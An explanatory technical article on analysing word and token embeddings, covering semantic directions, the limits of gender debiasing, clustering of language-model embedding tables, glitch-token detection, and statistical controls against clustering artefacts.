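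Subtraction was necessary, because projecting onto only one end of a scale gave a median correlation of 0.06. "Large" and "small" occur in similar contexts, so most of each vector reflects what they share, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared part.

To check whether extreme items such as whales and mice alone had produced the correlations, Grand and colleagues removed up to ten of the most extreme items from each significant combination. The median correlation dropped from 0.61 to 0.47, but people's ratings also became less consistent, and the two declines did not differ significantly.

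The result depends on the embedding. The median was 0.41 for FastText, another static embedding, 0.33 for word2vec, 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for ELMo. The contextual models, BERT and ELMo, therefore had no advantage over GloVe on this test.

### What remains after a direction is removed

Removing a direction that captures a property may not remove the property itself. Researchers tried this approach to rid embeddings of gender stereotypes. They measured the bias of a word such as "nurse" by its projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016, sets the projection onto a gender direction to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. GN-GloVe, a 2018 variant of GloVe, concentrates gender in one coordinate during training, and users can then drop that coordinate.

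In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether debiasing had removed the gender associations. Leaving out words like "mother", they took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias in the original embeddings, and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters with k-means. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

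| Test | Hard debiasing, before | After | GN-GloVe, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means clusters match original bias (%) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words (%) | 98.3 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Correlation of original bias with share of male neighbours | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

For GN-GloVe, "before" means ordinary GloVe trained on the same corpus. Guessing would give 50 percent on the first two tests, so most of the information remained.

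The reason is visible in the algebra. Removing a direction $g$ of length 1 from two vectors $u$ and $v$ changes their dot product from $u \cdot v$ to

$$u \cdot v - (u \cdot g)(v \cdot g).$$

If two word vectors have length 1 and each projects 0.2 onto $g$, removing those projections lowers their similarity by only 0.04. "Nurse" is then no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which have also lost their projections onto $g$.

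The two clusters may partly reflect topics. The words with the strongest male bias include "teammates", "rookie" and "knee_surgery", and those with the strongest female bias include "breastfeeding", "diets" and "sew". An embedding could separate sport from clothing and childcare without representing gender as such. This matters more for claims about what the embedding represents than for Gonen and Goldberg's purpose, since a program that screens job applications could still favour men by relying on such words. A test within one topic, such as sport, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

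In their words, the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". The same caution applies to any scale built from opposites. A word with a projection near zero is neutral along that line, but clustering may still reveal the property elsewhere. Houghton and colleagues found something similar in contextual vectors, where a probe could still distinguish nouns from verbs after they had removed the general noun-verb direction.

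### Costs and limits of a single vector

Static embeddings take little computation to produce. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports training speeds of billions of words per hour on a single machine. Researchers can therefore change the corpus or the counts, compute new vectors and see what happens to the structure, as the teams that deleted months and word pairs did. Repeating such an experiment on a large language model would require retraining it. The results are also easy to inspect, because anyone can read a list of neighbours or check which words define a scale.

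The main drawback is that all the senses of a word share one vector. Suppose half the uses of "bank" refer to rivers and half to money, and "water" occurs nine times as often as chance near the first sense and exactly as often as chance near the second. The combined counts for "bank" give a ratio of 5, the average of the two, which matches neither sense. Korchinski and colleagues name "bank" as a case their theory doesn't cover, and Karkada and colleagues left out "May" when they plotted the months after removing the months' co-occurrences with each other.

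Frequency affects the vectors at both ends of the scale. Word2vec randomly discards occurrences of common words, with a probability of

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{t}{f}},$$

where $f$ is the word's share of the corpus and $t$ is typically 0.00001. For "the", at 5 percent of a text, the program throws away almost 99 percent of occurrences. Mikolov and colleagues found that this speeds up training and improves the vectors of rare words. Rare items remain unreliable, however. For the astronaut Alan Bean, one version of their model gave "moonwalker" as the closest entry, and another, trained on the same news text, gave "Rebbeca Naomi". A strange neighbour of a rare word is more likely to be noise than a discovery, so it's sensible to train the embedding again or use a second one before interpreting it.

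Static embeddings also reveal little about how a model processes sentences. Skip-gram ignores the order of the words within its window, and adding up word vectors gives the same result for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The meanings of "Air" and "Canada" don't combine to mean an airline, so Mikolov and colleagues treated common phrases as single words. A language model has to combine words as it processes text, and the effect can be seen in the ring of months. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the ring formed by the model's month vectors became more circular from layer to layer.

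## Analysing the token embedding table of a language model

A language model's token embedding table looks much like a set of word2vec vectors, and researchers can analyse it with the same methods. But its rows are learned differently from word2vec's vectors, which affects what the analysis can show.

### How the table differs from word2vec

The table has one row per token, rather than one per word as in word2vec. Before the model's training starts, a separate algorithm, usually byte-pair encoding, builds the list of tokens by repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) points out that this procedure ignores linguistics. The resulting list mixes words, endings, fragments and punctuation, and includes several versions of many words. RoBERTa, for example, has separate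 rows for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG", and further rows for versions that follow a space.

Skip-gram training pulls similar words directly towards each other, whereas in a language model the training error reaches the input rows through all the layers above them. The rows and layers change together, and in principle the layers could learn to interpret a token even if its row were arbitrary.

Many models, however, use the same table again at the output, where the dot product of a token's row with the final vector gives that token's score as a prediction. BERT, RoBERTa and Google's Gemma models have such tables, called tied, while Llama 3 8B and 70B have separate tables for input and output. The rows of a tied table are more like word2vec vectors, because tokens that fit the same contexts must have high dot products with the same final vectors.

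### 200 clusters of RoBERTa tokens

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used the table to address a debate in the philosophy of language about how much of a word's meaning in a sentence is fixed in advance and how much comes from the context. According to the most radical position, meaning eliminativism, words have no stored meanings. A transformer would fit this position if the rows of its embedding table were placeholders, perhaps with some grammatical information, and the attention steps supplied all the meaning.

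Grindrod and Grindrod used k-means to divide the 50,265 rows of RoBERTa-base's token embedding table into 200 clusters, then read the tokens in every cluster. The largest cluster had 1,524 tokens and the smallest had one. They set aside 74 clusters that either contained only symbols and word pieces or were tiny groups for a particular word or fragment. They listed 67 of the rest as the clearest cases of grouping by meaning, including these five.

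| Their label | Five tokens nearest the centre |
| --- | --- |
| Body parts | legs, knee, neck, thigh, muscles |
| Smell | smell, smelled, smells, scent, aroma |
| Division | split, divided, separated, separating, divide |
| Sports teams | Seahawks, Celtics, Falcons, Lakers, Redskins |
| Commerce | transformation, implementation, reduction, evaluation, inception |

The smell and division clusters are good evidence because they mix word forms that a purely grammatical grouping would separate. The commerce label is doubtful because all five words end in "-tion", which explains the cluster better than the topic does. Two people interpreted the clusters without random groups for comparison, so they will have made some mistakes of this kind, but dozens of clear cases remain.

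Many other clusters group tokens by spelling or grammar, such as words ending in "-ing" or adverbs ending in "-ly". Spelling also splits groups that share a meaning. First names fill one cluster for tokens that follow a space and another for tokens that don't, and colours and flavours fill a capitalised cluster ("Blue", "Chocolate") and a lower-case one ("orange", "chocolate"). There are therefore fewer distinct meanings than meaningful clusters. Some of the discarded word pieces also had a pattern, with one cluster containing endings of place names, such as "ville" and "ford".

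### Testing the clusters against word ratings

To supplement their reading of the clusters, Grindrod and Grindrod tested whether the clusters were related to five published sets of word ratings. When a word had several rows, they gave the rating to only one, so that duplicates would not inflate the result. For each scale, they sorted the rated words into bands by the whole-number part of the rating and compared each cluster's counts per band with those of the full vocabulary.

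The worked example is cluster 172, whose central words are "horrible", "bizarre", "ridiculous", "disgusting" and "terrible". It contains 340 words rated for valence, or pleasantness. The expected counts below are based on the share of all rated words in each valence band.

| Valence | Expected in a random group | Found in cluster 172 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 (least pleasant) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 22 | 117 |
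| 3 to 4 | 38 | 149 |
| 4 to 5 | 68 | 52 |
| 5 to 6 | 117 | 12 |
| 6 to 7 | 68 | 6 |
| 7 and above | 24 | 0 |

If $p_j$ is the share of all rated words in band $j$, the probability that $m$ randomly drawn words have exactly the counts $C_1, \dots, C_8$ is

$$P(C) = \frac{m!}{C_1! \cdots C_8!} \prod_{j} p_j^{C_j}.$$

For cluster 172, the natural logarithm of this probability is −354.7. Any exact set of counts is improbable, but a typical random group of 340 words would score only about −19. For each cluster, Grindrod and Grindrod drew 100,000 random groups of the same size, and they called the cluster sensitive to a rating if fewer than 5 of those groups scored as low as the cluster did. With 200 clusters and five ratings, chance alone would produce only about 0.05 such results in total.

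| Rating | Tokens rated | Sensitive clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 10,574 | 36 |
| Valence | 8,751 | 27 |
| Iconicity (how far a word's form resembles its meaning, as in "fizzle") | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |

In all, 73 clusters were sensitive to at least one rating, and none to all five. Grindrod and Grindrod discount two of the taboo clusters, which had only one rated word each. A single word can't be improbable enough to pass the test, because even the rarest band holds about one in a thousand of the rated words. The program may therefore have mishandled very small clusters.

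They also warn that a cluster may reflect another property that correlates with the rating. For example, three clusters sensitive to taboo were labelled "medical terms", "sex, gender, and sexual terms" and "negative events". Words in these groups are more likely to be taboo, but the groups are not defined by taboo. They are most sceptical of the iconicity result, because short words tend to be more iconic and the clusters may reflect word length.

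Still, they argue that clusters organised only by syntax or word form could not plausibly correlate with ratings of this kind. This is too optimistic for concreteness, because adverbs in "-ly" and nouns in "-tion" are nearly all abstract, so a cluster based on either ending would probably pass the test. The correlation with valence is harder to explain by syntax or word form. The central words of cluster 175 are "incredible", "fantastic", "remarkable", "amazing" and "magnificent". Like the central words of cluster 172, they are adjectives that express a strong reaction, and neither grammar nor spelling would separate the two groups. RoBERTa's rows must therefore contain some information about meaning.

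### Agreement with human categories

RoBERTa-base is a small model from 2019, and its table may not be typical. Zimmerman and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Wen-Yi and Mimno that the geometry of these tables differs between model families. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, using categories that people had judged in three psychology studies from the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds.

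For each model, they averaged the embedding rows of each item's tokens and ran k-means on the averages, with as many clusters as there were human categories. They then placed each item in the sentence frame "This is a ..." and clustered the contextual vectors from every layer the same way. They measured agreement with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 at chance.

They report averages of about 0.45 for the tables and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 at its best layer, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. However, their appendix lists the table scores model by model, and none exceeds 0.29. The appendix may also contain errors, because it includes negative values of normalised mutual information, a measure that can't be negative. It is therefore uncertain how well the tables match human categories,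 although BERT and its relatives score higher than most models that generate text in both sets of figures.

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. To test whether the embeddings reflect such judgments, Shani and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between each item's embedding and that of its category name, then correlated the similarities with human ratings of typicality. The table shows results for the largest of the three datasets, which has 552 items. DeBERTa is a later variant of BERT.

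| Model | Category agreement, token table (appendix) | Typicality correlation, token table | Typicality correlation, best clustering layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| word2vec | – | 0.35 | – |
| GloVe | – | 0.33 | – |

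Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries of human categories but mostly miss their internal structure. But similarity to a category name is a crude test of that structure. Grand and colleagues also got poor results when they projected onto only one end of a scale. Still, word2vec and GloVe reach about 0.35 on the same test, so the test alone can't explain why most language models score lower.

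Shani and colleagues attribute the gap to training objectives, suggesting that models trained to represent text organise words by meaning more than models trained to predict the next token do. Splitting words into pieces may also explain part of the gap. The items average 1.65 tokens in BERT but 2.19 in Llama, and the average of two fragments' rows may have little to do with the meaning of the whole word. However, Shani and colleagues found no correlation between token counts and their results, and RoBERTa-large clusters the items fairly well despite averaging 2.30 tokens per item. Tied tables aren't a sufficient explanation, since the first Gemma models have them and score below 0.06.

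Two of their other conclusions are weaker. They report a trade-off: the layers that separate categories best are systematically worse at typicality. But on the largest dataset, the correlation with typicality is lower in the best clustering layer than in the token embedding table for 15 models, higher for 13 and unchanged for two. They also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, but the score they use penalises squared distances from cluster centres. K-means minimises those same distances, so its clusters have a built-in advantage over categories drawn up by people.

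### Directions between opposites

A table can also contain meaning that does not show up as clusters. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for scales such as kind–cruel in the tables of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, by projecting words onto directions as others had done with GloVe. They used ten pairs of opposites per scale and gave each pair equal weight:

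$$d = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{w_j^{+} - w_j^{-}}{\lVert w_j^{+} - w_j^{-} \rVert}.$$

Here $w_j^{+}$ and $w_j^{-}$ are the rows for the two opposites in pair $j$. A word's score is the cosine between its row and $d$. They compared these scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans, keeping 28 scales and the 301 words that were single tokens in the models.

In the Gemma models, the scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The correlations were moderately weaker in Llama and Qwen. These results still contrast strikingly with Shani and colleagues' appendix, where clusters from the Llama 3 tables barely match human categories. The two studies used different words and addressed different questions, and Kozlowski and colleagues avoided the problem of word pieces. But the comparison suggests that a few dozen well-chosen words can reveal structure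 that k-means misses.

People who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and the directions for such related scales point partly the same way. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosines between directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey. Three principal components accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the variation in the words' scores on the 28 scales, whereas three out of 28 unrelated scales would account for only about 11 percent. The first component ran from bad to good, as it does in human ratings. The second matched less well, since it was something like strength in the survey but ran from bland to colourful in Gemma.

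A common practice called whitening rescales the vectors so that they spread equally in all directions. Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20 percent. Kozlowski and colleagues take this as evidence that the overlap between directions is part of the meaning rather than noise.

They also tested whether the model responds to these directions. They moved one token's row along a direction by 35 percent of the row's length, rescaled it to its original length and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, made Gemma more likely to choose "kind" over "cruel". Such side effects were larger when the directions of the two scales had a higher cosine. For the most closely aligned pairs, the smallest Gemma model's answers shifted by about 10 percentage points. The layers above the table therefore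 respond to these directions, although the altered rows don't belong to any real word.

The follow-up *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) looked for the same structure in the middle layers. It gave each model four prompts about each word, such as "Define the word ...", and averaged the contextual vectors. This allowed it to use all 360 survey words, including those that a tokenizer splits. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, correlations with human ratings on 32 scales ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Results for two Qwen3 models were similar.

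Adding a direction to the word's vectors in a middle layer also produced side effects in proportion to the cosine between scales. These side effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect on the intended scale, so the larger model may just be less responsive to the intervention. The study doesn't show how much of the middle-layer structure comes from the table, because the layers can add information as they process the prompts. Measuring the same words and scales at every layer of one model would help separate what comes from the table from what the layers add.

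### When the structure appears in training

In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed the token embedding tables of two models through training, using 153 saved versions of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. They compared distances instead of clusters. For every pair of words, they computed one distance from the table and another from a linguistic resource. The linguistic distance might be 0 for two words with the same part of speech and 1 otherwise. They then correlated the two lists of distances.

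In Pythia, the correlation with human judgements of word similarity came close to its final value within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. The correlations with parts of speech and verb classes peaked after about 15 percent of training and then fell slightly. The results for OLMo were similar, except that the correlation with parts of speech kept rising.

The finished Pythia table captures similarity, as between "car" and "truck", better than relatedness, as between "car" and "road". Its distances had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings on similar pairs but only 0.21 on related pairs, whereas GloVe scored 0.59 and 0.50. A cluster from a token table is therefore more likely to contain words of one kind than words on one topic. Pythia's table may capture less relatedness than GloVe because a language model can get associations such as "car" and "road" from its later layers,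 while GloVe has to put everything into one vector.

The embeddings kept changing long after these correlations levelled off. The pairs that drew closest together after step 20,000 were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. Distances also reflected word frequency more and more as training went on, so frequency is a possible explanation for any cluster found in a trained model's table.

Rare words raise a further problem because every row starts with random values, which training changes as the token appears. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups and found that only the top 100 had lost all trace of their starting values. The other nine groups are also common words, so rows for rare tokens probably retain even more of their starting values. Some odd neighbours in a token table may therefore result from these random values.

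### Finding poorly trained tokens

Some tokens have a row in the embedding table but hardly ever appear in the training data. This happens because developers often build the tokenizer and train the model on different text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary that made some later models behave erratically. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed that such tokens are easy to find in the table.

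At every prediction, training lowers the scores of every token except the correct one. The output rows of tokens that are never correct therefore all move in the same direction and end up close together. In a separate input table, the row of an unseen token receives no training signal, so it stays near its small starting values, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay. When a model uses one table for both input and output, Land and Bartolo look for rows that point the same way as those of known unused tokens. When the input table is separate, they look for unusually short rows in it. They confirm the candidates by prompting the model to repeat them.

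In OLMo, checking the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens found 175 of the 191 bad tokens identified by checking the whole vocabulary. In most models, between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary failed the check. Researchers can also use the method to compare tokenizers. *MUTANT* (2025) added dummy tokens that never occurred in training, counted the real tokens nearby, and found far fewer with a tokenizer that allowed multi-word tokens than with an ordinary one.

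Clustering can also narrow the search for faulty tokens. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) linked each row to its 50 nearest neighbours, divided this network into dense groups and tested a sample from each group. Across eight models, 99 percent of the tokens they flagged were faulty, and they found 63 percent of all faulty tokens in about a fifth of the time a full check took. With k-means, only 30 percent of the flagged tokens were faulty and they found 24 percent of all faulty tokens, but they limited this method to flagging one of its 50 clusters.

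The number of faulty tokens depends heavily on the definition. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, count a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length. By this standard, 17 percent of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B is faulty, while Land and Bartolo confirmed only about 0.4 percent for Llama 3 8B. A model can miscount the letters of a well-trained token, so the lower figure better indicates how many tokens are poorly trained. It makes sense to remove these tokens before clustering a token table, because they may otherwise form a tight cluster unrelated to language.

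### What a meaningful table shows about the model

The evidence from RoBERTa and from the semantic directions shows that the rows are more than placeholders. Grindrod and Grindrod also conclude that language models require a store of word meanings. Clustering can't establish this, because training may put information into the rows even if the layers could have worked it out from the surrounding words, and the clusters would look the same either way. The experiment with "winter" shows that changing a row can change an answer, but it doesn't show how much the model normally depends on the row's position along that direction.

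How well organised a token embedding table appears depends on whether the categories being tested belong to words or to their uses in context. In Michael and colleagues' work, the static BERT embeddings used as a baseline carried almost no information about the annotators' categories, but most of the tasks depended on context, which a static embedding lacks. In Shani and colleagues' appendix, BERT-large's embedding table is among the best at grouping nouns into categories such as furniture and birds.

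A poor result for the table is also weak evidence about the rest of the model. The rows of Llama 3 70B's table barely cluster by human category, but this doesn't show that the model can't tell furniture from birds, because its layers can combine word pieces and add information the table lacks. In Shani and colleagues' experiments, contextual vectors generally matched human categories better than the table's rows did, although picking each model's best layer after seeing the scores exaggerates the improvement. Choosing the layer using one set of words and measuring the improvement on another would be fairer.

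## Checking that the structure is not an artefact

K-means and Ward clustering divide any set of vectors into groups, even random noise. A researcher who finds clusters of nouns therefore has to show that the vectors really form separate groups, and that grammar explains those groups better than spelling, frequency or topic does.

### Groups in data without groups

Take a large sample of numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The numbers form a single bell curve with no gap, but k-means with K = 2 cuts them at 0 and returns two clusters. The positive numbers average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, and the negative ones average −0.80. Replacing every number with its cluster's average therefore keeps

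$$\left(\sqrt{2/\pi}\right)^2 = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

of the variance. A report that two clusters account for 64 percent of the variance sounds like evidence of two groups, but a distribution with no groups gives the same figure. The table compares it with three others.

| Numbers | Real groups | Variance accounted for by a split at the mean (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal distribution | None | 64 |
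| Evenly spread between two limits | None | 75 |
| Two equal normal groups, centres 2 standard deviations apart | Two | 68 |
| Two equal normal groups, centres 4 standard deviations apart | Two | 81 |

Evenly spread numbers beat two real but overlapping groups, so the percentage alone can't settle the question.

With many dimensions, the share depends on the shape of the cloud. If $\lambda_1$ is the variance along the longest direction, a formula in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) implies that splitting a normal cloud in two accounts for

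$$\frac{2}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

of its variance. That is under 0.1 percent for a perfectly round cloud in 768 dimensions, but 32 percent if one direction holds half the variance. Anisotropic layers, where one or two directions dominate, can therefore produce impressive splits without containing any groups.

A null distribution shows what to expect from data without groups. The SigClust test, as *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) describes it, fits a single normal distribution to the data and draws many artificial datasets from it. It splits each dataset in two with k-means and records how much variance remains within the clusters. If less variance remains in the real data than in nearly all the artificial datasets, the split is stronger than a single normal distribution would plausibly produce. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical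 Clustering* (2014) extends the idea to the merge trees that hierarchical clustering builds.

A significant result rules out only the normal distribution. Evenly spread numbers would also produce one, and the ring of months in word embeddings might too, although neither has any gaps. The 2016 study uses a more general null distribution, which only needs a single peak.

Held-out data also show that a cluster's centre always fits its own members too well, because it is their average. In a cluster of five unrelated vectors, the average squared distance from the centre is only 80 percent of the total variance for the members but 120 percent for new vectors, so an apparent gain of 20 percent becomes a loss of 20 percent. The effect is largest in tiny clusters and falls to half a percent in a cluster of 200.

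Repeating the clustering on different samples reveals arbitrary boundaries in a round cloud of points, because any cut through the middle is about as good as any other and each sample gives different clusters. But k-means will split an elongated cloud across its long axis every time, and the two halves will also fit held-out data well. Stable clusters can therefore still be slices of a continuum, so the comparison with a null distribution is still necessary.

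### Why the most prominent property wins

Even when the groups are real, they may not be the ones the researcher wants. Suppose each word has two independent yes-or-no properties, each true of half the words. One property shifts the vector by a distance of 3, and the other by 2 in a perpendicular direction. A property that splits the words in half and shifts them by $d$ contributes $d^2/4$ to the variance, so the first contributes 2.25 and the second 1. K-means with K = 2 will split the words by the first property, although a probe could predict the second perfectly. With K = 4, K-means could find all four combinations.

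Rare properties are at a further disadvantage. A property that is true of a share $p$ of the words contributes $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance, so a category that covers 5 percent of the words has to lie 2.3 times as far from the rest as one that covers half of them to contribute the same amount.

Prominence in this sense isn't the same as importance to the model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) points out that one could stretch a direction in the vectors and rescale the later layers to compensate. The model would behave exactly as before, but the clusters could change.

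In text, the competing properties often overlap with grammar. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) divided the tokens of a web corpus into 16 clusters. One cluster's most frequent members were "National", "State", "House", "New", "News", "City" and "Google". These tokens may have been grouped because they form parts of proper names, because they are capitalised or because they appear in news reports. The same ambiguity affects the matches that Dalvi and colleagues found in BERT's final layer. English capitalises proper nouns, so many clusters may match both capitalisation and a part of speech. In 3.5 percent of the clusters, nearly all the words came from the start of a sentence, where English also uses a capital. Clustering the same text in lower case would help separate grammar from capitalisation, although BERT's cased version might handle lower-case text less well.

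### The banana and shed experiment

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by deliberately adding a distracting property. They were trying to find a language model's knowledge of whether a film review was positive. They made two versions of each prompt, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative", and took the model's vectors for both. They then standardised each set of vectors separately to remove the difference between the two endings.

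They tested three methods for finding the two groups without labels. The first was k-means with K = 2, and the second split the data along its top principal component. The third, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that gives confident and opposite answers for the two versions. All three separated positive from negative reviews well on ordinary prompts to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

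The team then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent. K-means and the principal component sorted the prompts largely by the added word. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results over 50 random starts, many of which perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. The vectors still contained the sentiment of the review, which showed up as a weaker grouping within each of these two sets.

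A more natural distractor had a similar effect. When the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the methods may have tracked only whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself. They also prove that any yes-or-no property of the prompts can perfectly satisfy the requirements of contrast-consistent search, so those requirements can't single out knowledge. Which property the method finds depends on other things, such as how prominent the property is.

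Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) used clustering as a partial remedy in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They averaged the two vectors of each pair, which should cancel the difference between a true and a false answer, and clustered the averages. These clusters reflect distractors such as the added word. Standardising the vectors within each cluster removes most of the distractor's effect. The table shows accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

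| Distractor | Method | Usual standardising | Within clusters | Classifier trained on labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random word | Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Random word | Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Contrast-consistent search | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

They found the distractors generally less damaging than Farquhar and colleagues had. On three models, they also failed to replicate another experiment, in which Alice's opinion was only implied. The remedy is harder to apply to parts of speech, because words don't come in pairs in which the grammatical differences average out. Standardising capitalised and lower-case words separately would remove the effect of capitalisation, but it would also remove much of the difference between proper nouns and other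 words.

The latest follow-up, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), supports the basic finding with more realistic distractors. It tested how well methods could pick the correct solution to maths problems using Llama 3.1 8B. For most methods, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered accuracy by over 10 percentage points, extra punctuation by less than 5, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement is the most prominent of these cues to the model. This is plausible but somewhat circular, since they infer a cue's prominence from the damage it does. Measuring each cue's share of the variance beforehand would make their explanation a real prediction.

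### Controls and what they can rule out

Each of the following controls changes one thing and checks whether the clusters, or their match with a linguistic category, remain.

| Control | If the result remains | If it disappears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | Repeated tokens, spelling or the network's design can produce it | It depends on training |
| Static embeddings of the same words | It doesn't require context | It depends on context |
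| Shuffled labels | The match is no better than chance | The match exceeds chance |
| Shuffled contexts | It comes from the words themselves, or from the topic | It depends on the original sentence |
| Matched frequency | Frequency doesn't explain it | Frequency may explain it |
| Other seeds | It doesn't depend on the random start | It may be an accident of one run |
| Other values of K | It isn't specific to one number of clusters | The boundary may be arbitrary |
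| Another corpus | It isn't specific to one text | It may reflect topic or genre |

**Untrained models.** The best evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, whose features can play much the same role as clusters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. A language model described each feature and then used the description to recognise new examples. At the largest size, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained model. The gap was wider in small models.

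*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports the opposite. It searched for features in the models' raw dimensions and found none out of 200 in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B. It found one in an untrained Mistral 7B, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

The two findings are compatible if the random features mostly represent single words. A random embedding table gives "dog" the same vector every time, but places it no closer to "cat" than to "although". Heap and colleagues found that features from random models responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models covered more tokens in higher layers. When they gave a trained model a fresh random vector for each occurrence of a token, the scores fell almost to chance. An untrained model can therefore easily produce clusters of a repeated word or a shared word piece, so a cluster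 of many differently spelled nouns is much better evidence of learning.

Repeated words cause a similar problem for trained probes. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) removed test items that a probe could have answered by memorising the training data. Performance then fell more for random models than for trained ones in 11 of 17 datasets. On a phrase-labelling task, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 25 percent with a random BERT and 12 percent with the trained one. For clusters, the equivalent precaution is to count each distinct word once.

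**Static embeddings.** Training shapes the embedding table too, so a good score from static embeddings doesn't make the structure an artefact. It does limit what the researcher can credit to the layers. Gupta and colleagues found that multilingual BERT's best layer was only about 12 points more accurate on parts of speech than its static embeddings, so most of the accuracy doesn't require context. Michael and colleagues' static baseline mostly failed because their tasks depended on context.

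**Shuffled labels and contexts.** Adjusted mutual information corrects for chance matches. For other scores, randomly reassigning words to clusters of the same sizes gives the chance level. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* uses a related control that assigns each token a fixed random cluster. Because every cluster is equally likely, the random clusters have roughly equal numbers of tokens, which k-means clusters usually don't. Permuting the existing assignments would preserve the k-means cluster sizes.

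Shuffling the words within each sentence destroys the syntax but keeps the topic. Moving a word into an unrelated sentence changes both. If verbs still cluster after both changes, the clusters probably reflect which words are usually verbs. An ambiguous word such as "walk" is a sharper test because its noun and verb uses should separate in real sentences and mix in shuffled ones.

**Matched frequency.** The researcher checks whether the cluster still stands out against a comparison group that matches each of its words with another of similar frequency. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters, using artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder tested accounted for 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost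 exclusively the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent. K-means may have a similar bias because common words contribute more vectors.

Ward clustering has no random start, so repeating it on another sample of words takes the place of rerunning it with different seeds. Michael and colleagues trained their classifier five times and found the same broad patterns each time. They also report similar results when they allowed more than 32 subclasses.

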